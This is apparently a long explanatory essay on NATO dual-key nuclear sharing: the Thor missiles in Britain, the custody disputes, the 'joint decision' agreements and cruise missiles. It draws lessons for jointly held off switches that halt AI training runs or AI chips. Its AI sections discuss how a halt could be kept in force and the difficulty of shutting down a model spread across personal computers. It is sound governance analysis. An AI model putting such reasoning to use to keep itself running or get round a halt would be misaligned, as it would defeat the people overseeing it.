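# NATO dual-key nuclear sharing as a model for jointly held AI off switches

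## Two keys, custody and off switches: the background

A dual-key arrangement requires two governments each to perform a separate act before a weapon can be used, so either can prevent its use. The name comes from a real pair of keys. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles at bases in England, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. A British officer held the key that started the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. The historians Twigge and Scott, in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, call this a "physical veto" for each government. Without the British key the missile would stay in its shelter, and without the American key it could at worst fly with a warhead that would not explode.

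NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, still keeps American nuclear bombs in Europe under a related plan called nuclear sharing. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) defines this as letting countries without nuclear weapons operate the launchers that would deliver a nuclear-armed state's weapons in wartime. A host state is an ally that keeps American weapons on its territory and whose forces may deliver them.

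AI policy researchers have considered a similar arrangement for the computers that train AI systems. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list "multiparty control" over risky training runs among the ways to enforce limits on AI development, though they disagree among themselves about which of the listed measures, if any, would be desirable. The nuclear arrangement is an obvious source of experience because governments have used it in some form since the 1950s.

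### Why the allies got a key and not a warhead

The United States committed nuclear weapons to NATO in July 1953, and the first warheads reached Europe in September 1954. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 turned this deployment into a sharing arrangement by showing that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. Washington wanted missiles in Europe quickly, because its Thor and Jupiter missiles could hit the Soviet Union only from there. At a summit in Paris that December, NATO's heads of government agreed to set up stocks of nuclear warheads on the continent, ready for the allies' defence.

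The allies had their own reasons for wanting some control over the missiles. In Britain, the Labour opposition was attacking Harold Macmillan's government for knowing little about American nuclear operations on British soil and having little control over them, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, was protesting against the missiles. Macmillan's negotiators therefore pressed for some physical control, or at least the appearance of it. The Pentagon wanted allied forces to be nearly as ready as American ones.

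American law barred the United States from simply giving weapons to its allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission, and even the American armed forces took more than a decade to get them. Section 92 of the Act, which Congress added in 1954 and which is now in Title 42 of the US Code, makes it a crime for any person to transfer, acquire or possess an atomic weapon outside the exceptions in section 91. Congress widened those exceptions in 1958, but they still don't cover the transfer of a complete weapon to an ally. The President may now let an ally have non-nuclear parts of weapons systems, reactors for military use such as submarine propulsion, and nuclear material, provided that the ally contributes substantially to the common defence and that the transfer poses no unreasonable risk. To receive parts of the weapons themselves, or material to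 put into weapons, the ally must also have made substantial progress towards its own bomb, as Britain had by 1958.

So a host state could have the missile, the crew, the base and a veto, while the warhead stayed American.

### Custody, and what counted as keeping it

Custody means legal and physical possession of the warheads, a narrower role than guarding them. The host state's troops protected the storage sites against saboteurs and enemy soldiers, while American custodians controlled access to the warheads. The US Department of Defense's official account of these years, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), records the working test, which was that access had to be tight enough that "it would take an act of force to obtain either weapons or information" without authorisation.

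Some American crews could not have custody of nuclear weapons either. As late as January 1969, state National Guard troops manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States, which used nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. Guardsmen could not have custody because they were not employees of the Department of Defense, and at each site a separate federal detachment controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

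The rule of exclusive American custody was easy to keep while a warhead was in storage. With slow weapons such as the Honest John battlefield rocket, the American custodian held back either the nuclear capsule or the arming plug until an authenticated order arrived. Thor missiles had to be ready too quickly for this. Planners estimated that they would take 15 minutes to prepare with warheads already fitted, 24 hours with warheads stored at the main Thor bases, and 57 hours with warheads stored at Lakenheath. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so storing the warheads separately would have made the missiles nearly useless. But once a warhead was on a missile, the Americans controlled it only by holding one of the two keys. Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, was told bluntly that if holding a key amounted to exclusive custody, the ally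 with the other key could claim exclusive custody too.

By 1960 Washington was divided three ways over whether the United States kept custody of nuclear weapons deployed with allied forces. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought that an American weapon loaded on an allied aircraft was in joint custody and that Congress would have to change the law to permit it. Representative Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, would accept a loaded aircraft on the ground but thought that American custody ended at takeoff. The Defense and State Departments held that the United States had never lost custody. They conceded that two keys gave joint control of the missile system, but argued that the United States still had full possession of the warhead because an American officer controlled the final moment of launch.

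Anderson seems to have had the stronger argument. The Pentagon's test measured how hard it would be to take a weapon, but the statute is about who possesses it, and a lone custodian standing beside someone else's armed aircraft barely possesses the weapon. The dispute matters beyond the law of the 1950s because it distinguishes a key that proves you hold the object from one that only lets you interfere with the person who does.

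### Vetoes, and the two ways to fail

A dual-key system gives each of two governments a veto over firing a weapon, but neither can fire it alone. Any system of nuclear control has to prevent unauthorized use and ensure that weapons can be used when ordered, and the dual key helps only with the first.

Controls on nuclear weapons have two jobs. They must prevent accidental launch and unauthorised use by a rogue crew, a thief or an ally acting alone. They must also ensure that when the proper leaders give the order, the weapon works and the crew can fire it in time. Extra locks and extra people help with prevention, but nearly all of them make an authorised launch less reliable, because each is one more thing that can be missing, slow or broken. A second key cannot make an authorised launch more likely. This is a real drawback for a deterrent, which depends on the enemy believing that the order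 would be carried out. According to the Pentagon's history, quick reaction was "not by any means compatible" with protection against accidental launch. Pressure for readiness led to the Thor warheads being moved from storage to the missiles, and engineers later tried to recover some of the lost control by putting code locks inside the weapons.

The arrangements differ by weapon. Thor was a strategic weapon under joint British and American control. The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey came under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe. With aircraft, the ally's own pilots must take off and deliver the bomb, and that flight is its separate act.

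| System | Dates | Missiles or aircraft | Warheads or bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain | Agreement February 1958; first operational June 1959; last missiles off station August 1963 | 60 missiles, American in origin, with Royal Air Force crews | American, under American custodial officers |
| Jupiter in Italy | In place by 1962 | 30 missiles, American in origin, under NATO command | American, under American custodians |
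| Jupiter in Turkey | In place by 1962 | 15 missiles, American in origin, under NATO command | American, under American custodians |
| Allied aircraft with American bombs | NATO stockpile decision December 1957; armed aircraft on alert from 1960 | Allied air forces' F-84F and F-100 fighter-bombers | American, with an American custodian in control until release |
| NATO nuclear sharing today | Continuing | Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft; American aircraft for the bombs at Aviano in Italy and Incirlik in Turkey | About 100 American B61 bombs at six bases in five countries |

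The United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe at the peak in 1971. The present-day count is an outside estimate that Kristensen and colleagues made in 2023. Expert estimates had not changed by July 2026, when an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *НАТО обсъжда разполагането на още американски ядрени оръжия в Европа*, repeated the same figure from the German news agency DPA and reported that NATO was discussing whether to place more American weapons in Europe. The official position on custody is as firm as it was in 1957. In a statement updated in May 2026, NATO says the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs.

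### What a training run is, and what an off switch would stop

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output follows from a given input. Training is the process that sets the weights. A computer feeds the network a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with the next batch. A training run is this whole process from start to finish. The size of a run depends mainly on how many weights there are, how much data the developer uses and how many times the run goes through the data. It is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training is the most computationally demanding part of building a model, as Sastry and colleagues explain. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training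 and run copies of it for users, which is called inference.

A single chip would take too long to complete a large training run, so developers split the work across many specialised chips, descended from the graphics processors that researchers applied to neural networks around 2010 to 2012. These chips must constantly exchange partial results. Long distances slow the exchange, so developers usually put the chips together in one large data centre. In 2024 a large run already took thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

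Proposals for controlling AI tend to focus on hardware because chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished weights, which are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Inspectors can count chips, an owner or a government can deny a user access to them, and their supply chain runs through a small number of companies. A data centre with thousands of chips is also hard to hide. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised system trained on modest computing power can still be dangerous, and controls on large clusters would miss it.

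An AI off switch is the technical and legal capacity to stop AI training, or the use of AI chips, on demand. The crudest version is a breaker on a data centre's power supply and someone with the legal right to throw it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and think governments should build the capacity for a coordinated halt. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separates restrictions on training from restrictions on post-training and on inference. Stopping a training run prevents a more capable model from being created, but it does not affect existing models. If an existing model is the danger, the switch has to stop the chips it runs on.

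Stopping a training run also leaves behind the weights that developers save at intervals. The run can resume from the last saved copy, and a half-trained model may be useful by itself. A halt therefore lasts only as long as someone keeps the chips off or the saved files locked up. The switch also works only on the chips it controls. Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly simple, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

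### Holding back and interrupting

A dual key prevents an act from starting, while an AI off switch must stop one that is already under way. Whether the nuclear model can work for AI depends largely on that difference.

A Thor missile stayed on its base unless its crew launched it, and the crew turned the keys at the end of a countdown whose earlier steps could all be reversed. A lost key, a dead telephone line or a quarrel between the two governments would each have meant no launch. The missile's default state, meaning what happens when the keyholders do nothing or cannot agree, was therefore safe without anyone having to design it that way. A training run, by contrast, continues once started until it finishes or somebody interrupts it, so a dead telephone line would leave it running.

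The effect of putting two keys on a data centre therefore depends on what the keys do. If both governments must turn a key to stop a run, either can keep it going by refusing, so the veto that could prevent a missile launch would instead prevent a shutdown. If both must keep approving the run for it to continue, either can end it, but somebody would have to build chips or data centres that stop automatically when approval lapses. The main fear with a missile was an unauthorised launch. With an AI switch, governments would have to worry about a run that continues after a valid order to stop, and also about unauthorised stops, because a rival or hacker who could trigger them could halt a country's AI industry at will.

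The two arrangements also differ in who possesses the hardware. The United States put its own warheads on its allies' soil and kept an American officer next to them. A government that agreed to a joint AI switch would more likely have the chips on its own territory, held by its own companies, so the foreign keyholder would control neither the chips nor the site. The foreign partner's key would be useful only to the extent that the chips were hard to turn back on without it.

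## What "joint decision" meant on paper

In the spring of 1948, American and British commanders agreed that the United States could use Britain as a base for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The British government had no recognised say in ordering them. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised each other during the war that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that arrangement.

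After the Korean War began in 1950, the US Air Force started delivering bomb casings to British bases but kept the nuclear capsules in America. The British Chiefs of Staff wanted their government to have a say in the weapons' use. On 30 November President Truman told reporters that there had always been "active consideration" of using nuclear weapons in Korea, and the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington the following week. Truman promised him in person to consult London before any use of the bomb, unless America was attacked.

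According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified government files, Attlee asked Truman to put his promise in writing. Truman refused because he thought writing down a man's word made it no better. The public statement after the visit committed him only to keeping the British "informed". His advisers then tried to remove the promise from the meeting record too, but the British would not accept the change.

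### A promise about bases

Attlee's government next sought a narrower promise that no American nuclear strike would be launched from British airfields without British consent. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, was sympathetic and called it a "life and death matter" for the British. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief, suspected the British of angling for an "implied commitment", and Paul Nitze of the State Department opposed anything that would limit American sovereignty. The two sides settled on the phrase "joint decision", which British ministers could use in the House of Commons.

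The phrase became public on 9 January 1952, in the communiqué from Truman's talks with Winston Churchill, who was Prime Minister again. The two governments reaffirmed their understanding that any use of the American bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". They added the condition that the decision would be made "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time" (Truman Library, 1952).

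The National Security Archive calls the condition an escape clause. Circumstances might not leave time for a joint decision. Truman had approved the wording on the basis that he would consult London if British bases were involved and time permitted. The promise also covered only bases, not weapons, so a bomber that took off from the United States did not need London's agreement.

The promise also did not cover preparations. In December 1957 the Labour MP George Brown asked which part of it governed the American bombers in Britain that stood on fifteen-minute alert. Harold Macmillan, by then Prime Minister, replied that the promise had nothing to do with the forces' readiness (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1957). In May 1960 he told MPs that it applied to any emergency use of the bases, nuclear or not, which was wider than people assumed (Hansard, *United States Bases United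 Kingdom*).

Churchill's Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, tried in March 1953 to recover the broader promise that Truman had made to Attlee. President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, refused. They were willing to reaffirm the sentence about bases, and Eisenhower assured Eden that in an emergency he would take "every possible step to consult". They worried that other allies would learn of any stronger promise and ask for a veto of their own.

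### The Thor agreement

Macmillan and Eisenhower agreed in principle on American missiles for Britain in March 1957, and detailed negotiations lasted until the following February. Late in 1957 the British asked for an extra paragraph covering any further missiles that might go to American bases after Britain had received its first four squadrons. An American dispatch to Dulles said the paragraph would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The earliest mention of the two-key procedure that Twigge and Scott found is in a draft technical agreement of late January 1958, which also tied the missiles to the American Strategic Air Command rather than to NATO's commander in Europe.

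The Americans still wanted the missiles to belong visibly to the alliance. They told Selwyn Lloyd, the British Foreign Secretary, that there would be no deployment unless the text referred to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Their draft made launch a matter for joint decision "in the light of the undertaking" in Article 5, and then spelled out that undertaking.

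On 16 February 1958, two days before the expected signing, Macmillan, in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, asked for three changes:

- **Crews.** The agreement should state that British personnel would man and operate the missiles. The Americans had wanted to be able to crew the first squadron themselves if the British were not yet trained, and Macmillan warned that any public hint of this would mean "hell to pay".
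- **The decision to launch.** The governments should decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time", "having regard to" Article 5 but without reciting it. He feared that people would read the American draft to mean an automatic launch if anyone attacked an ally, though he admitted that a careful reader would not.
- **Duration.** The draft would have kept the agreement in force "indefinitely". He proposed at least five years, after which either government could leave on six months' notice.

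Dulles and the Defense Secretary, Neil McElroy, preferred the American wording but advised Eisenhower to accept the change, since the reference to Article 5 survived. The second change therefore affected how the clause would look in Parliament more than what it required. The third was more substantive because it gave each government the right to leave from a set date.

Eisenhower accepted all the new wording on 22 February, in a message sent to London in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1958). He called the question of crews "largely a technicality", because the two governments would have joint operational control whoever manned the missiles, just as they did at the American bomber bases in Britain. He overstated the similarity, since Britain was about to have its own crews and a key at the Thor sites but had only a sentence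 in a communiqué to rely on at the bomber bases.

The agreement the two governments signed that day, which the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) prints in full, has ten short paragraphs and does not mention keys. Paragraph 7 uses Macmillan's wording and makes launching the missiles a matter for joint decision. Under paragraph 3 Britain would own the missiles as soon as it could man them, and under paragraph 8 the warheads would stay "in full United States ownership, custody and control". The air forces dealt with the practical arrangements in a technical agreement of 26 June 1958.

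Britain's veto over Thor came from hardware and crews, and the published text recorded only the principle behind it. The phrase about circumstances let an American President act alone with bombers, but not with Thor, because the missile could not be launched without a British officer.

### A secret procedure for deciding

Britain and the United States still had to work out how the President and the Prime Minister would decide together in the few minutes before an attack. Macmillan raised this with Eisenhower in April 1958. Sir Patrick Dean, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, and Robert Murphy of the State Department wrote a secret procedure within weeks. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) traces the procedure to the British government's need for its own retaliation procedures and to pressure from Parliament for an agreement on consultation. It applied to American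 nuclear forces in Britain and to British forces with American warheads, such as the Thor squadrons.

The Murphy-Dean Agreement provided for a conference call between the two leaders if circumstances allowed. With long warning, they could consider whether to strike first. If radar showed an incoming attack, commanders could launch their bombers at once, but the crews could not cross a fixed line without definite orders. The bombers could thus escape destruction on the ground before anyone had decided to use them. Commanders could not launch Thor missiles this way, because nobody could call them back.

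The United States still refused Britain a veto over American forces based there if it thought a sudden attack called for immediate retaliation. When Macmillan agreed in 1960 to let American Polaris submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland, he suggested that any missile launch within 100 miles of Britain be a joint decision. Eisenhower promised not to launch from British territorial waters without Britain's consent. He offered only to take every possible step to consult Britain before launches elsewhere, and Macmillan had to keep even this private, as a "gentleman's agreement".

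British governments asked each new President to confirm these understandings. They also wanted freedom of action, so they had British bombers carrying British weapons excluded from joint decision in the version that Kennedy confirmed in February 1961.

### The stockpile agreements with other allies

The other allies had less on paper about control. After the NATO summit of December 1957, the United States negotiated a separate stockpile agreement with each ally whose forces could deliver nuclear weapons. In a memorandum of 28 February 1961, State Department officials admitted that these agreements "neither expressly define nor imply" how the United States would exercise control.

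The clause for West Germany, quoted as typical, made custody of the weapons "the responsibility of the United States" and provided for American personnel there. Another clause covered what would happen "when the weapons are released by appropriate authority", but did not commit the United States to release them at any particular time. Once released, the weapons would come under procedures set by NATO's commander in Europe.

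The officials had seen the vagueness as an advantage. An agreement that did not specify a method of custody left the United States free to use guarded storage bunkers or any other method that American law allowed, so the diplomats signed without asking the Pentagon what it intended to do. By 1960 they had reason to ask, because Congress was questioning them about custody, the Thor arrangements had attracted publicity, and the United States had assured the Soviet government that it kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons stockpiled for NATO.

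The State Department sent a man to inspect typical sites that summer, but he got only as far as Paris because General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, objected. The Pentagon did not hand over the technical agreements with allied forces until 30 January 1961. American diplomats had therefore assured Moscow about custody of the weapons before they knew how the arrangements worked.

The memorandum was partly an attempt to get the President to give the State Department a supervisory role over the military. Its main argument was that once warheads were on weapons, nobody could judge a custody arrangement "without seeing the actual setup", and that still seems right to me about any such agreement.

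### Cruise missiles without a British key

In December 1979 NATO decided to place new American missiles in Europe in answer to the Soviet SS-20. Britain was to take 160 ground-launched cruise missiles, which were small pilotless aircraft with nuclear warheads. Crews could drive them out of their bases and fire them from the countryside. The Americans would own and operate them. Margaret Thatcher explained in a 1982 letter from 10 Downing Street to David Owen, a former Labour Foreign Secretary, that her government relied on the 1952 wording. By early 1983 some 35 of her own Conservative MPs had signed a motion calling for a dual key.

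Michael Heseltine, the Defence Secretary, confirmed to MPs on 1 February 1983 that "the offer of a dual key was available", but said the government had seen no case for the extra strain on the defence budget (Hansard, *Cruise Missiles*). In a written answer that day, he said a dual key would require many hundreds of millions of pounds and more than 1,000 British service personnel (Hansard, 1983). Three weeks later his deputy, Peter Blaker, put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years (Hansard). This figure came from a broad estimate the ministry had made in 1979 and covered missiles, launchers, support equipment and spares, but not the crews' pay.

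The £1 billion was the price of buying the whole missile force, not of fitting a second lock. Heseltine defended it on 1 March, again in Hansard's *Cruise Missiles*, by arguing that every dual-key system depended on the ally owning and operating the weapon, as Britain had with Thor. Thor is a good precedent for ownership but a weak one for the cost, since Britain acquired those missiles through an American military aid programme.

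In the House of Lords on 21 April, Lord Kennet asked about a cheaper arrangement, a small British force whose participation would be physically necessary for any launch. Lord Belstead replied for the government that a key brought "the obligations and responsibilities of ownership", according to Hansard. He conceded that ministers had neither costed Kennet's version nor put it to the Americans. Blaker had said, also in Hansard, that the government considered and rejected a dual key at the time of the 1979 decision.

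When ministers met on 8 March 1983, they gave each other different reasons. The minutes, released as the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), do not mention the £1 billion. Ministers thought a dual-key missile would deter the Soviet Union less than one the Americans could fire alone. They feared that asking for a key would look like an attempt to restrain the United States and could damage co-operation on the Trident missiles Britain was buying. They also expected Italy to ask for a key. The whole 1979 plan might then collapse, because West Germany would accept the new missiles only if another European country took them on similar terms, and it could not take even an indirect share in controlling weapons that could reach Soviet territory. Cost may have counted for more in 1979, but by 1983 it was at most part of the explanation.

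Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department also complained that British ministers had begun to speak publicly of "joint control" when the agreed words were "joint decision". The British wanted a joint decision before armed missiles left Greenham Common, the first base to receive them, but the Americans thought that firing a weapon needed a political decision while moving it out of danger was a matter for the military commander.

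As a compromise, Thatcher insisted that any such move have her agreement but allowed NATO's commander standing authority to disperse the missiles in an emergency. Heseltine had told MPs a week earlier that the missiles could not leave their bases without the Prime Minister's agreement. Hansard records that in November, as the first missiles arrived, he spoke of a "categoric undertaking" to that effect. Unless the Americans had dropped the emergency exception by then, he was promising more than ministers had privately accepted.

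### What each arrangement gives a host

| | Consultation | Joint decision | Physical key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The American and British pledge to NATO in 1962 to consult "if time permits" | American bombers in Britain from 1952; cruise missiles from 1983 | Thor, 1959 to 1963 |
| What the host gains | Warning and a chance to argue | A recognised right to refuse | The means to prevent a launch |
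| If there is no time to talk | The United States decides alone | The United States can cite the circumstances and decide alone | The missile stays where it is |
| If the United States ignores the host | The host can complain | The host can accuse it of breaking an agreement | The launch fails unless someone gets round the key |
| What the host must provide | Nothing further | A base | A base, crews and, on the British government's account, ownership of the missile |

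A promise of joint decision is worth more than the middle column of the table may suggest. A President who broke it would damage an alliance he needed, and ministers in 1983 thought it hardly conceivable that one would. They also considered having the Prime Minister's assent sent separately through British channels, so that the base could not treat an order to fire as valid without it. That would have given Britain nearly as much control as a key at little cost, though it would still have depended on American crews obeying the rule.

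A host that holds a key can prevent a launch by doing nothing, but if it has only a promise of joint decision, the other side may be free to act when the host doesn't respond. A treaty on an AI off switch that provided only for "joint decision" would leave it just as unclear what happens when one party doesn't respond.

In 1958 a State Department official, Richard Breithut, observed that British governments had two fears about American nuclear weapons: that the Americans might not come to Britain's defence in time, and that they might drag Britain into a war they had started. A British key helps only with the second fear. Denzil Davies, a Labour opponent of the missiles, made much the same point in March 1983 when he asked Heseltine whether British control would defeat the purpose of weapons that the Europeans had wanted precisely because they were American. Lord Paget, a Labour peer, drew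 the opposite conclusion because he thought Moscow might attack Britain to destroy the missiles first if it believed that the Americans alone controlled them.

A key would have given Britain only limited protection, even against the second fear. Ministers noted at their March meeting that a President who expected Britain to refuse could still use the many other weapons under sole American control.

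## Launching Thor with two keys

The Royal Air Force spread its 60 Thors over 20 sites in eastern England, with three missiles at each site. Four of the sites were main bases, at Driffield, Hemswell, Feltwell and North Luffenham, and each main base had four satellite stations around it.

The 1958 agreement required a joint decision to fire, so each air force needed its own way of sending the order. According to Twigge and Scott, the technical agreement of June 1958 had the two orders go out simultaneously by separate routes. The American order went from the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers, through its 7th Air Division in Britain to the squadrons. The British order went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command headquarters. The routes met only at the missile site, where each officer waited for the order from his own side.

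Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, adds that the two countries kept consultation links at every level, from the Prime Minister down to the units that would fire the weapons. Gower is a retired rear admiral who was the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command and communications. He thinks these links added complexity, and that Britain no longer needed them once the American weapons had left.

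Bomber Command also had spare communication lines, and a lower headquarters could take over if a Soviet attack destroyed the main one. Its commander-in-chief had advance authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions. In the worst case, an air marshal, rather than the Prime Minister, might have made the British half of a joint decision.

### Crews who could not yet launch alone

In May 1959, a month before Bomber Command declared the first Thors operational, the RAF still did not know how the two sides would work together on a launch. Swihart (1959), a State Department official, recorded a briefing that the US Air Force gave British officers at the Pentagon that month in *Operational Status of THORS*. According to his record, the British wanted to know "who literally does what to what" with the warheads and wanted to rehearse with dummies. They lacked up-to-date firing manuals,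 the latest American survey of the launch sites, and an overall picture of what their own men had learned in training.

Both sides agreed that British and American personnel could launch the missiles with help from the contractors, but that the British could not yet do it alone. For the moment, the American veto did not depend on a key, because the RAF did not know how to fire a Thor without American help.

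Air Vice Marshal Tuthill, who led the British party, said he would recommend a joint statement giving an optimistic impression of the missiles' readiness. After the meeting an American general, Wilson, told Swihart he thought the real British worry was that their regulations barred nuclear warheads from the roads. According to another American general, Moore, the RAF was trying to keep this from the Prime Minister. These accounts are American hearsay, and the British officers had not mentioned the problem in the meeting. If the regulations did bar warheads from the roads, that was awkward, because the plan at the time was to keep the warheads away from the missiles.

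### The decision to fit the warheads

The original plan was to hold the warheads in central storage and move them to the missiles only when a crisis developed. That kept custody simple, but in November 1959 planners estimated that it meant a wait of 24 or 57 hours, depending on the store, instead of 15 minutes. For the longer estimates, the planners assumed that the warheads could travel, so either somebody had found a way around the road regulations by then or the planners had set them aside.

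Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the US Air Force, heard about Thor's expected readiness at a briefing in Britain and threatened to complain to Congress. The RAF agreed with him, and in March 1960 the Air Ministry argued that the missile's operational readiness "demands that the warhead should be fitted".

British ministers hesitated, partly because they worried that lightning might strike a missile and set off its warhead. Officials thought the risk too remote to matter, but it still delayed the decision. The warning time mattered more, because British intelligence expected only 24 hours' notice and even the quicker of the two storage plans needed at least that long.

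Meanwhile, Congress was asking who really had custody of American weapons in allied hands. On 2 February 1960, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy discussed the question with officials in a closed session. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* recounts that a well-informed story about the meeting appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning. President Eisenhower discussed the subject publicly that day, and Senator Anderson, the committee's chairman, felt obliged to issue his own statement.

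Secretary of State Herter received a letter of 16 May bluntly warning that an ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody too. Twigge and Scott identify the writer only as "Anderson", but he was very probably the senator. He called the American position a "strained interpretation" of exclusive custody. The Pentagon had earlier assured Congress that it would protect the weapons "separate from the carrying vehicle".

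The decision to fit the warheads came that same month. In July a Bomber Command directive required the Thors to be able to react "within tactical warning at all times", meaning in the minutes between the detection of an attack and its arrival.

The old delay of a day or more had hampered the RAF, but it had also protected the Americans. An ally who wanted to seize a stored warhead would have had to break into the store, move the warhead by road and fit it to a missile, which would have given Washington hours to notice and object. Once the warheads were on the missiles, launch took only 15 minutes from the order.

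### The countdown

Until the order came, a Thor lay on its side in a shelter that the crew could roll back. George Stalker, who had been a launch control officer, described the sequence to Twigge and Scott in five phases:

1. The crew checked the equipment and the targeting data and started the countdown.
2. They rolled back the shelter, raised the missile upright and entered the target.
3. They loaded the fuel, then rechecked the target data and the valves.
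4. They switched the missile to its own power supply and, if necessary, topped up the liquid oxygen in which the fuel burned.
5. They received authenticated launch codes, the two officers turned their keys, and the engine started.

According to Stalker, the British launch key and the American arming key were used only in the fifth phase, when the missile was already upright and fuelled. Because the codes also came last, a crew could begin the countdown while the British and American governments were still discussing whether to fire.

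A crew could pause with the missile upright and empty, eight minutes from launch, or fuelled, two minutes from launch. After about two hours fuelled, the liquid oxygen froze some of the components, and the crew had to unload the missile and give it six hours to recover. To avoid losing the whole force at once, Bomber Command could hold only 15 of the 60 missiles at two minutes. Safety rules also restricted this, because they forbade loading fuel into a fully armed missile.

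The Air Staff nonetheless meant to use these pauses in a crisis. Air Marshal Hudleston, its vice-chief, explained the plan to Bomber Command in August 1959. When Britain's bombers took off under orders to turn back unless told otherwise, the Thors would advance to eight minutes from launch, and some to two minutes if practicable. If leaders then decided to send the bombers on, they would have to commit the missiles at the same moment, which Hudleston called "one and the same decision".

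The force became quicker with practice. In July 1960 the plan was to keep 40 missiles at 30 minutes' readiness, another ten available within six hours and the rest within two days. From October 1961 Bomber Command had to keep at least 65 per cent of the force, or 39 missiles, at 15 minutes' readiness. By then the countdown took 13 or 14 minutes. Stalker recalled that changes to the missiles around Driffield cut it to nine by letting crews load fuel while the missile was still being raised.

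### A missile armed by accident

In 1960 a British launch control officer armed a Thor by accident when he leaned on the equipment that took the American key. Twigge and Scott learned of this from a former squadron leader, Colin Burch. After the crew reported the fault, the US Air Force and Douglas, the missile's manufacturer, immediately began correcting it on every Thor. Both governments played the incident down.

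The missile did not launch and the warhead did not explode. But arming the warhead was the one step reserved for the American officer, and a British officer had done it by accident. The British half of the system still worked, so a rogue crew that knew of the fault could have launched an armed missile without the Americans.

British crews also looked for ways round the two keys, which Stalker called "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think the intention was constructive. This is plausible, because the crews sat beside the equipment every day and were well placed to find faults its designers had missed. But that familiarity also gave them the best chance of defeating the American key, which was meant to restrain them.

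In September 1962 American officials told Britain that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles simultaneously. They were speaking of American missiles in general, and it is not clear whether they included Thor. Twigge and Scott judge that engineers had apparently removed the risk of accidental launch by the Cuban crisis the following month.

### Why the British veto was firmer

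The United States relied more on the two keys than Britain did, because only one American took part in the launch procedure. He normally kept his key locked in a safe, and Thor never had the code locks that the United States later put inside its weapons. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis without him. They add that nothing suggests any crew ever considered it.

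The Americans had no comparable way to bypass the British. A single officer could not have rolled back the shelter and then raised, fuelled and fired the missile if the crew refused to help. Twigge and Scott therefore find it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden the British veto.

Britain seems to have had the stronger veto, though neither veto was ever tested, so this judgement rests on what each country could have done. Britain could refuse to turn its key or to do any of the other work that a launch required, while America could only withhold its key. The American veto had been stronger in the spring of 1959, when the RAF still needed American instruction to launch at all. It weakened as British crews were trained, which also made the missiles more useful.

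In practice, the British half of the arrangement was harder to bypass than the American half, which relied on trust. Macmillan's critics had feared nearly the reverse in 1958.

### Fifty-nine missiles, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of American cities. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October, had the British ambassador formally briefed on the 21st, and announced a naval blockade the next day. His advisers pressed him to bomb the sites or invade.

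On 22 October Macmillan told General Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, that mobilisation had sometimes caused war, which was his main fear about Britain's own forces. Woolven's *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* reconstructs the events of Saturday 27 October from official papers. At 11 a.m. Macmillan met the Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Thomas Pike. Macmillan did not want Bomber Command alerted, but he wanted it ready to take appropriate steps if necessary. Pike passed this on to Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded both the bombers and the Thors, and told him to be on the alert and keep his key people on station. At 1 p.m. Cross ordered Alert Condition 3, a precautionary stage, with instructions to keep everything unobtrusive.

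Fifty-nine of the 60 Thors came to 15 minutes' readiness, and the RAF used the other for training. Bomber Command said it had managed this "simply by use of the telephone". According to Scott's *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 65 per cent of the force stood at 15 minutes on any normal day. The alert therefore added about 20 missiles, bringing the total at that readiness to some 85 megatons.

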